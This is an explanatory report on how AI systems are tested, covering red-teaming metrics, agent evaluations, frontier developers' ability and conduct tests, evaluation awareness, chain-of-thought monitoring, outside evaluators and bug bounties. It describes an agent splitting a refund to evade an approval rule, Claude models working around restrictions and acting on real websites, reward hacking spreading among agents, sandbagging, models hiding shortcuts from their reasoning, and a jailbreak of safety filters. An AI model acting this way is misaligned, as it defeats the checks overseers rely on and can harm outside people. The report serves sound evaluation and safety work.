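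Red teaming also requires a definition of a successful attack. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found that 30% of 76 research papers on red teaming did not define harm. They ran eight automatic graders on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models, and the success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Llama-2 appeared more vulnerable than Llama-3 under one grader (4.4% against 1.9%) but less vulnerable under another (3.5% against 7.7%). A human annotator found little difference between the models. The second grader had counted many plain refusals as successful attacks, mostly because they mentioned bombs or other weapons.

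A judge's error rates can also differ between systems, as they did in Fiedler's test, even when its overall accuracy is the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. More than half of the tools that CSET reviewed use AI judges, and CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable the scores are.

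Some of the requests used in red teaming may be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one set of "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering that request raises a model's attack success rate, even though there is nothing wrong with answering it.

### Misleading results

A screenshot of one terrible reply proves that the failure can happen, which may be reason enough to fix it. It doesn't show how often customers will encounter the failure or whether a rival's product is any better.

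Low attack success rates should be treated with suspicion when they come from the people who built the defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, and for most of these the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. This doesn't show how much difference using outsiders made, because Nasr and colleagues also spent far more effort and tailored each attack to the defence. However, builders have little reason to attack their own work that hard.

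Fixes can be too narrow. If the shop blocks only the exact sentence that a tester used, the fix will pass the retest but may not stop a customer who phrases the request differently. Two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but over 95% of attacks that adapted to them. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) found the same pattern in leading models. Known disguises for harmful requests worked at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts per model, and nearly all the successes came from a program that rewrote its request after each refusal. The program usually needed only one or two rewrites, so the shop's retest should include at least a few rounds of rewriting.

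When an exercise finds nothing, it may also be because the testers weren't very good. CSET suggests running the same exercise on a version of the system without its protections. If the testers can't break that version either, their failure to break the protected one is no evidence that the protections work.

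## Testing agents that act over many steps

The shop's assistant looks up orders and issues refunds as well as writing replies, so a tester has to find out what it did and can't just grade each reply by itself. A careless test can also pay out real money.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves agents out of its July 2026 guidance because they raise extra questions, such as how reliable an agent is, how to configure its sandbox and how to design its scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step). It refers evaluators to more specialised work, including NIST AI 800-2.

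### The environment and the simulated customer

The tester first builds a copy of the environment the agent will work in. For the shop, this means an order database of invented customers, the current policy documents, and a refund tool that returns the same error messages as the real one but writes to a test ledger. Software resets the database before each run so that refunds from one run don't affect the next.

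The test also needs a customer. Staff can't script the customer's replies in advance because the agent's questions depend on what it finds, so a language model plays the part, following instructions the agent can't see. Those instructions might be to return a coat, give the order number only when asked, and accept store credit after one refusal.

The simulated customer can spoil a run. If it gives the order number in its first message, the agent never has to ask for it. If it invents an order, the agent may fail even if it works correctly. The *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations* from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, distinguishes real failures from spurious ones caused by the set-up, such as a broken tool. The shop can do the same by reading every failed run and some successful ones, and it can report how many runs it discarded.

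A simulation provides evidence only about the kind of work it includes. Lu and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes on tasks from real companies, and scores ranged from 62 out of 100 in technology research to 30 in human resources. If a simulation is crude, the model may also detect that it is being tested.

### Checking the result and the steps

When a run ends, code compares the database with its expected state. The comparison should cover the whole database, because otherwise an agent that issues the right refund but also cancels someone else's order will pass.

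The final state doesn't show how the agent reached it. Suppose staff must approve any refund above $100, and the shop owes a customer $150 for a coat.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | Tries to refund $150, and the tool asks for approval | Same |
| Next step | Asks staff, who approve | Issues two refunds of $75 |
| Final state | Customer has $150 | Customer has $150 |
| Outcome check | Pass | Pass |
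| Trace check | Pass | Fail |

Agent B evaded the approval rule, and next time it may do so for a customer who is owed nothing. The trace records both payments, so a few lines of code can catch this by adding up the refunds on each order and checking for an approval.

Trace checks can also be too strict. If the tester accepts only one sequence of steps, an agent can fail merely for reading the policy before the customer's order. It is better to list the steps that must happen and those that must never happen, and allow any others. Code can enforce firm limits, while an AI judge can look for vaguer faults, such as pressing a customer to take store credit. The shop has to measure the judge's errors on full traces, since a judge that grades single replies well may miss one bad step among fifty. Lu and colleagues analysed more than 90 benchmarks relevant to agents and found that most grade each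 task by only one method.

Outcome checks can be badly wrong even on well-known benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes. Some of its tasks should leave the database unchanged, as when a passenger asks for a refund that the airline's rules don't allow, so an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, had too few tests to catch some wrong solutions. Such flaws made scores too high or too low by up to 100% in relative terms. Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist, which reduced the overestimate on one security benchmark by 33%.

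As a simple check, the shop can run an agent that does nothing through its own test set. Any task this agent passes needs a second condition for success, such as a reply that explains why the customer can't have a refund.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, an agent's chance of at least one success in $k$ runs is $1-(1-p)^k$, the same formula as for repeated attacks. The chance that all $k$ runs succeed is $p^k$.

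Benchmark reports often call the first of these pass@k and the second pass^k. Over eight runs they give very different pictures of the same agent:

| Success rate per run | At least one success in 8 | All 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | Over 99.99% | 43% |
| 99% | Over 99.99% | 92% |

The first measure suits work where someone can easily check several attempts and keep the best, as a programmer can by running the code. It is the wrong measure for refunds, because the agent gets only one attempt with each customer.

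The same multiplication applies within a single run. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without an error $0.99^{50}$, or 61%, of the time. To reach 90%, it would need to get about 99.8% of its steps right. These figures assume that any error makes the run fail. If the agent corrects half its errors, the 61% rises to about 78%. Testers should therefore include tasks in which a tool fails partway through, to see whether the agent recovers.

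Estimating the chance of eight successes in a row takes at least eight runs per task. If a task succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 9 successes in 10 runs and $k=8$, 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contain only successes, or 20%. Results for one task vary widely (10 successes in 10 would give 100%), so the tester averages them over many tasks. As with attacks, calculating the figure from the overall pass rate gives the wrong answer when tasks differ in difficulty. If half the tasks always succeed and the other half succeed 80% of the time, the average pass rate is 90%, but the chance of eight successes on a randomly chosen task is 58%, not the 43% calculated from the average.

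*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026) proposes twelve measures of reliability. They cover how consistent an agent is over repeated runs, how well it copes with altered conditions, whether its failures are predictable, and how severe they are.

### Claude's actions on real websites

A test that connects an agent to the real internet can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which appeared on 9 October, describes four kinds of action by Claude models:

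- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool that fetches web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and withheld most names, partly at the organisations' request. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, adds that the server belonged to a university and that, in another case, Claude queried a state agency's database without paying.

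The best-known case happened on 18 July. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The site's records show the tip marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. They did not learn of it until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

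Anthropic classes most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude cannot finish a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Agent B did the same when it split the refund. The false tip is a different kind of mistake, because the model was free to choose its own task and chose one it should never have carried out on a live site. PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, notes in its summary of the report that the detailed cases came from ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. A firm that never tests hacking skills could therefore have the same problem.

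Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts, starting in July with cybersecurity tests and then moving on to tests that deliberately gave Claude internet access. The review was still going on in October. Rijo notes that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected, so readers can't tell from it how often Claude behaves this way.

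Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools catch such behaviour reliably. The tools blocked every case in the report, but the company already knew about those cases.

### Isolating a test

Telling a model that it has no internet access does not isolate it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests. A tester can catch this error before the first run by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox.

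Deliberately connecting a test to the internet is also risky. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the model's usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The 95% confidence interval for the true rate in that set-up is 11% to 35%, using Wilson's formula. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

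If a task needs web pages, the tester can often use saved copies. If it needs the live site, software outside the agent's control should restrict the agent to approved addresses and block form submissions and payments. The link-shortening cases suggest that the restriction should apply to the final address a link leads to, as well as the one the agent requested. The shop's test refund tool should have no password for the real payment system, so that a set-up mistake can't cost money.

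Clearer tasks also help. According to PyTorchKR, Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures if the test questions had specified the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. But it adds that people give agents vague tasks every day. A test set with only perfectly specified tasks would therefore miss a common cause of failure. The shop should include vague requests, but run them where the agent can't reach anything real.

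Developers can also monitor agents while they run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Searching the logs afterwards is slower and can miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four break-ins. Anthropic discovered the fourth only after noticing that the scan had left out a set of transcripts with internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found no other case as severe.

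An agent that works well on saved pages may still struggle with a live site that has changed. Isolation still seems worthwhile for most tests. The shop can measure the difference later with a few supervised runs on the live site, in which a person approves every action that would have outside effects.

### Failures that appear only in groups

Testing one agent at a time can miss failures that start when agents see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete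 the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of the teammate. The team instructions also included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and this alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. A later experiment kept the instructions the same and varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record:

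| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Even on this fairer comparison, one example at least doubled the cheating rate in every model that cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. These results may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks, since Vaid cites an earlier study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

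Catching a cheat only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Agents seem to treat the "accepted" label as permission, because the same code spread much less without it. Agents can also learn a working method from the record, which would explain why some copied even a rejected cheat.

The evidence is mixed on whether cheating carries over to later problems. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference mostly disappeared (39% against 32%). In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

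All the tasks were programming problems with a planted fault, most experiments used a single model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often cheating would begin in an ordinary team of agents. Testers can still use the method. If several copies of the shop's assistant share notes on past cases, a tester can add a note in which one copy split a refund to avoid approval, mark it as accepted, and count how many other copies do the same.

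Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before the system accepts anything. In the experiments, after an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

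## How the largest developers test abilities and conduct before release

The shop's supplier can run tests that the shop can't, because it has the model without its filters and can record the model's internal activity and read the reasoning the model writes before answering. The largest developers use this access to test a model's abilities and conduct before release. Ability tests measure what the model could do for someone who wants to cause serious harm. Conduct tests measure how it tends to behave, for example whether it lies to users or gets around restrictions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish results in system cards, the long documents that accompany a new model, and in separate risk reports.

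### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

A threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add protections. To test whether a model could help with biological weapons, for example, the developer works out who might misuse the model and which steps that person would find hard, then picks tests of those steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 includes the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in laboratory work.

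Testers then try to get the best performance the model can give, a practice they call elicitation. They may use a version trained not to refuse, because a determined attacker may get past the released model's refusals. They may also give the model good tools and allow several attempts. If they don't try hard enough, they will underestimate how dangerous the model is.

Developers can rule out a danger if a model scores low on an easy test, since a model that can't answer a student's questions can't guide anyone through harder work. A high score is weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. Once models pass the easy tests, developers need slower and more expensive ones, such as trials in which novices attempt a task with and without the model's help.

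OpenAI's scale has a High level and a Critical level above it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in two areas. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for new ones (CB-2). The table also draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and on Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

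| Model | Release | Ability | Developer's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Cyberattacks | Treated as High |
| | | Biological and chemical weapons | Treated as High |
| | | AI self-improvement | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Cyberattacks | Critical |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons | Threshold met |
| | | New chemical and biological weapons | Threshold not met |
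| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | AI research | No significant end-to-end speed-up, though some parts are becoming automated |

The scales differ, so the table can't show which model is most dangerous. Results can also go out of date quickly, as when OpenAI's flagship went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in eight weeks. Reaching the threshold affected customers' access. Before the launch, OpenAI said Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities would go first to a group of testers, and later to more users for defensive work.

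Developers set these thresholds themselves and can change them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to two thresholds since the previous report, one for automating AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. A change may be an improvement if the old wording was vague, but it makes findings of "not met" harder to compare between reports. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews system cards in detail, described Anthropic's assessment of automated research in the card for its next model as gaslighting.

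A model could also stay below a threshold by answering badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Google's report covers this in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. One warning sign would be that a model does well on ordinary laboratory questions but much worse on equally difficult dangerous ones. Testers can also train the model briefly on a few correct answers. If its score on the other questions then jumps, it probably had the ability all along.

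### Conduct tests and automated audits

In a simple conduct test, the model gets a task and an opportunity to misbehave. The task might be impossible to complete honestly, as in Vaid's experiments, and the tester counts how often the model cheats. Google checks for specification gaming (meeting the wording of a task while defeating its purpose), cheating and overreach. This kind of testing has grown quickly. Google still called its approach to misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) "exploratory" in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Eleven months later, the Gemini 4 report had a full chapter on loss of control, with its own thresholds.

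People can write only so many scenarios, so developers also have one model probe another. An automated audit usually works like this:

1. A person gives the auditing model a short instruction, such as "find out whether the assistant hides its own mistakes".
2. The auditor invents a situation, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls.
3. It adapts to the replies, and may go back a few messages to try a different approach.
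4. An AI judge scores the whole transcript for behaviour such as deception or helping with misuse.
5. People read the worst transcripts, and ideally a random sample of the rest.

In the June audit of Mythos 5, Anthropic found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Audits are most useful for comparisons like this. The level itself is a poor estimate of what users will experience, because the auditor deliberately tries to provoke misbehaviour. Even the comparison is reliable only if both models are tested in the same scenarios and the judge is equally accurate on both, which Fiedler's biology test showed can't be assumed. If the auditor, the judge and the tested model all come from one company, they may also share blind spots.

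Developers find other problems by searching transcripts from training, testing and their own staff's use of the model. This can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for, as when Anthropic found that its models had acted on real websites. But if a model tries to disable a safeguard in 1 of every 10,000 training runs, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 random transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing it, so a program has to screen the transcripts first.

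### From results to a judgement of risk

Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, went through all of these steps. In the ability tests, it met CB-1 but not CB-2. Known prompt injections rarely worked on it, but a program trained to attack it often succeeded. In 35% of the automated audit transcripts, a check of the model's internal activity linked one of its choices to an awareness of being tested. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" for earlier models.

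Anthropic then released the model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5.1 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing biomedical research or defending against cyberattacks can apply for Mythos. A model can therefore exceed a threshold and still reach the public if the developer believes its safeguards will work.

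In its August risk report, which mainly covers Mythos 5 and a second model, Anthropic bases its rating on eight claims, since no single test produces a rating such as "low". One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Others are about whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved.

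Anthropic gives four lines of evidence for the "very unlikely" claim. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on either its experience with earlier models or the current alignment assessment, and only "somewhat unlikely" based on either its experience with deliberately bad training methods or its review of how it trained these models. Combining the four supports a stronger conclusion only if they would fail for different reasons. A badly misaligned model that recognises every test as a test could go undetected in all of them.

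Anthropic acknowledges in the report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some harmful behaviour may appear only in situations nobody tested. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch gaps in the argument but is weak evidence of whether Claude can be trusted.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Test scenarios often have giveaways, such as a company called "Acme", an empty inbox or an unusually easy chance to steal a password. A model that recognises them may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a good result is weaker evidence of how it normally behaves.

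Testers can look for this in what the model writes or in its internal activity. Anthropic's internal check has an investigating model examine each audit transcript with tools that translate the tested model's activity into readable descriptions. An AI judge then scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the evidence links awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the figures from the newest system card:

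| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Assuming each figure came from 1,000 independent transcripts, chance could easily explain the difference between 35% and 36% but is unlikely to explain the rise to 43%.

The main objection in cheema's critique is that Anthropic reports little or nothing about how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. That matters more than how often it occurs. A model might recognise a test and merely mention it, or it might drop a plan to deceive the user. Suppose a model behaves well in the 43% of audits where awareness affects a choice, and misbehaves in 2% of the others. The measured rate is then

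$$(1-0.43)\times 2\%\approx 1.1\%$$

although users, whose conversations don't look like tests, would experience something closer to 2%. That would be a tolerable error. A worse possibility is that the most serious scenarios are also the easiest to recognise. If the model recognises nearly all of those, the audits reveal almost nothing about how it would behave in a real emergency.

Counting a model's remarks about being tested is simpler, but the result is harder to interpret. Forkast, a news site, reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. (This 43% is unrelated to Anthropic's.) Apollo warned that a lower figure isn't clearly an improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol may recognise tests less often, or it may mention them less often.

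OpenAI also studies a broader behaviour it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario. A model that writes "a grader will probably check the file names" is metagaming, even if it has no settled view on whether it is in a test, in training or in real use. Studying metagaming avoids the difficult question of what the model believes and also covers cases where the model does worse work because it is trying to please a grader.

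Developers have several ways to reduce the problem, and each has limits.

Testers can make tests more realistic by using long, untidy message histories, working tools and plausible names. They can then ask a model to tell the test transcripts from real ones. If it is right only about half the time, the most obvious giveaways are gone. But a model that can't pick out a test when asked may still behave differently during one, and testers have to repeat the check for each new model. They should also vary the instructions, since METR (2026) believes that the prompts and the wording of a task can change how often a model cheats.

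Testers can also take an old conversation with a real user, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own. For the shop's assistant, this would mean replaying last month's refund requests. The earlier messages are real, so they don't reflect a test writer's habits. But if the new model looks up a different order, there is no recorded result, and software has to make one up. Real conversations also rarely contain the unusual temptations that auditors test, and developers need permission to use them.

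Finally, if testers find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies the model's recognition of a test, they can suppress it, rerun the scenarios and compare the results. This would supply the figure missing from cheema. Suppressing the pattern might also damage the model's general abilities, so testers should suppress an unrelated pattern of the same strength for comparison. Worse behaviour counts as evidence only if it appears when they suppress the first pattern and not when they suppress the second.

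In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Anthropic doesn't try to stop Claude from recognising tests. It still needs the tests above to find out whether Claude behaves consistently.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, which helps testers tell a mistake from a deliberate shortcut. If Agent B wrote that two payments of $75 would avoid the approval rule, testers wouldn't need to guess why it split the refund. An AI judge can search millions of such passages for plans to cheat, which is much easier than interpreting the model's internal activity.

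The method works only if the reasoning mentions what matters, and training can change that. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's full report. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. With the starting levels of the first two measures set to 100, the results were:

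| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Terms related to shortcuts in its reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

The penalty led to 61% less talk of shortcuts in the model's reasoning but 26% more signs of cheating in its solutions. A tester who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model had become more honest. This happens because a model can avoid the penalty by not mentioning the shortcut. That is often easier than not taking the shortcut, and the model keeps whatever reward the shortcut brings.

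If the signs in the solutions track real shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop therefore mostly means that the model wrote less about each shortcut, not that it left 61% of them out of its reasoning. By the end, a perfect reader of the reasoning would still have caught nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts.

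In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible for grading, talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The result still comes from only one small run, and the signs in the solutions measure cheating only indirectly. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. They also report that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

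A model may also be able to control what it writes without any such penalty. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can shape their reasoning on request. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A high score makes clean reasoning weaker evidence of good conduct, but it doesn't mean that the model hides anything.

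Written reasoning is therefore better for finding misconduct than for ruling it out. If a model writes out a plan to cheat, testers have good reason to investigate, but they also need to check what the model did even when its reasoning looks honest.

### What developers disclose

Most of these results come from the companies that sell the models, and readers can check few of them. According to Stanford HAI, developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The index scores developers on what they disclose about how they build their models, the models themselves and what happens after release. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Without the two lowest scores, the 2025 average would be about 46, still below the 2024 average.

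Most of the index, however, covers things other than safety tests. The largest gaps are in training data, computing resources and effects after release, so a company can score poorly and still publish a detailed system card. Stanford HAI's comparison of seven leading models is more relevant. Nearly all their developers report results on the same popular ability benchmarks, but few report results on shared benchmarks for safety, fairness and factual accuracy. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the latter. Developers also run their own tests, but if each uses different scenarios and judges, a buyer can't compare "low" misalignment at one company with "low" at another.

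A shared benchmark would not fully solve the problem, because it can become too easy. Most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, a standard set of safety tests. On another benchmark, AILuminate, nearly every system scored lower when testers tried to get around the system's protections.

Some developers also answer a common set of questions for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The questions are part of a voluntary reporting framework that follows the Hiroshima Process, the G7 countries' agreement on a code of conduct for advanced AI. Google's 2025 submission describes a "risk map" of safety, privacy, security, transparency and accountability, which its teams use to decide which risks matter for a launch and how to reduce them. The submission also explains Google's thresholds for severe risks. A government can learn from such answers whether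 a company has a procedure, but it needs test results to judge whether the procedure works.

System cards can also change after release. Two days after publishing the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic corrected several errors, including a mistake in its description of one result. OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment evaluations 19 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra and added the new results in an appendix. Both companies listed the changes openly. A hospital or shop that relies on a system card should save a dated copy and check for updates before it switches to a new model.

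## Testing by outside evaluators and bug bounties

Developers run most of the tests reported in their system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced who ran 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. Outside organisations ran the rest, about two per card, and the same few tested for several developers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large AI developers, expects outside evaluators to confirm a company's safety claims, bring independent methods and supply expertise. The terms these evaluators work under affect how much they can find.

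### The terms outsiders get

Terms differ from case to case, but they usually look something like this:

| Tester | Access | Time | Payment | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator invited before a release | Unreleased model, some company data | Days or weeks | None, or a fee from the developer | Developer often reviews the text |
| Embedded evaluator | Close to an employee's | Months | Donations, or the developer | Own conclusions, without confidential details |
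| Government institute | Unreleased model, if the developer agrees | Depends on the release date | Public money | Often a summary only |
| Independent researcher | Public product | No fixed limit | Grants or a salary | Usually free to publish |
| Bounty hunter | Public product or a special test version | While the programme is open | Per valid report | Often only with the developer's consent |

METR's pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 shows what an outside evaluator can do in a short engagement. METR (2026) worked unpaid and had ten business days of access to the model, including its reasoning. It ran a few tests of its own, but most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. An evaluator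 in this position can tell when the company's evidence doesn't support its conclusion, but would have much more trouble noticing evidence that the company left out.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often get little access, information or time, which makes their results less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. An evaluator who can reach a model only through its safety filters measures the filters as well as the model. One who tests an agent as if it were a chatbot will underestimate its abilities, and many earlier evaluations treated models as chatbots, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

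Government institutes can draw on public money and on security agencies' knowledge of real threats. Britain's AI Security Institute has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Like any evaluator testing a model before release, it needs enough time to check its results and report them while the developer can still act on them.

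Independent researchers can test a public product without permission. Chauvin and colleagues, for example, looked for unannounced model changes without asking any provider, but they couldn't see what had changed. Researchers who depend on public access also find a fault only after customers have been exposed to it.

### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, the company publishes which faults it pays for and how much. An outsider sends in the steps that produce a fault, and staff repeat them, check that nobody has already reported the fault, and pay. As in red teaming, staff have to repeat the steps several times and need a written definition of harm. Without that definition, they will spend their time arguing with outsiders about whether outputs such as swearing count.

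In a bounty program that ended in early 2025, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of its prototype safety filters, meaning a single method that would get the protected model to answer all ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a later version to the public for a week. Of 339 participants, four got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The later version refused fewer harmless requests, so its weakness may not have existed in the prototype. Either way, the first bounty's result was a poor predictor of how the revised filters would perform.

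The number of reports a bounty receives reveals little, since a hundred people may report the same fault. It is more useful to compare the valid, distinct faults with those staff already knew about. Suppose the shop's staff have found 20 faults in the assistant and a bounty finds 15, of which 10 are on the staff's list. The bounty has then found 5 faults that staff missed. If the two groups searched separately and every fault was equally easy to find, the estimated total is

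$$\frac{20\times 15}{10}=30$$

The two groups have found 25 faults between them, so about 5 are still unknown. The true number is probably higher, because both groups find the easy faults, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had far better access when it investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff to the work between 12 August and 29 October, or roughly 28 person-weeks, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

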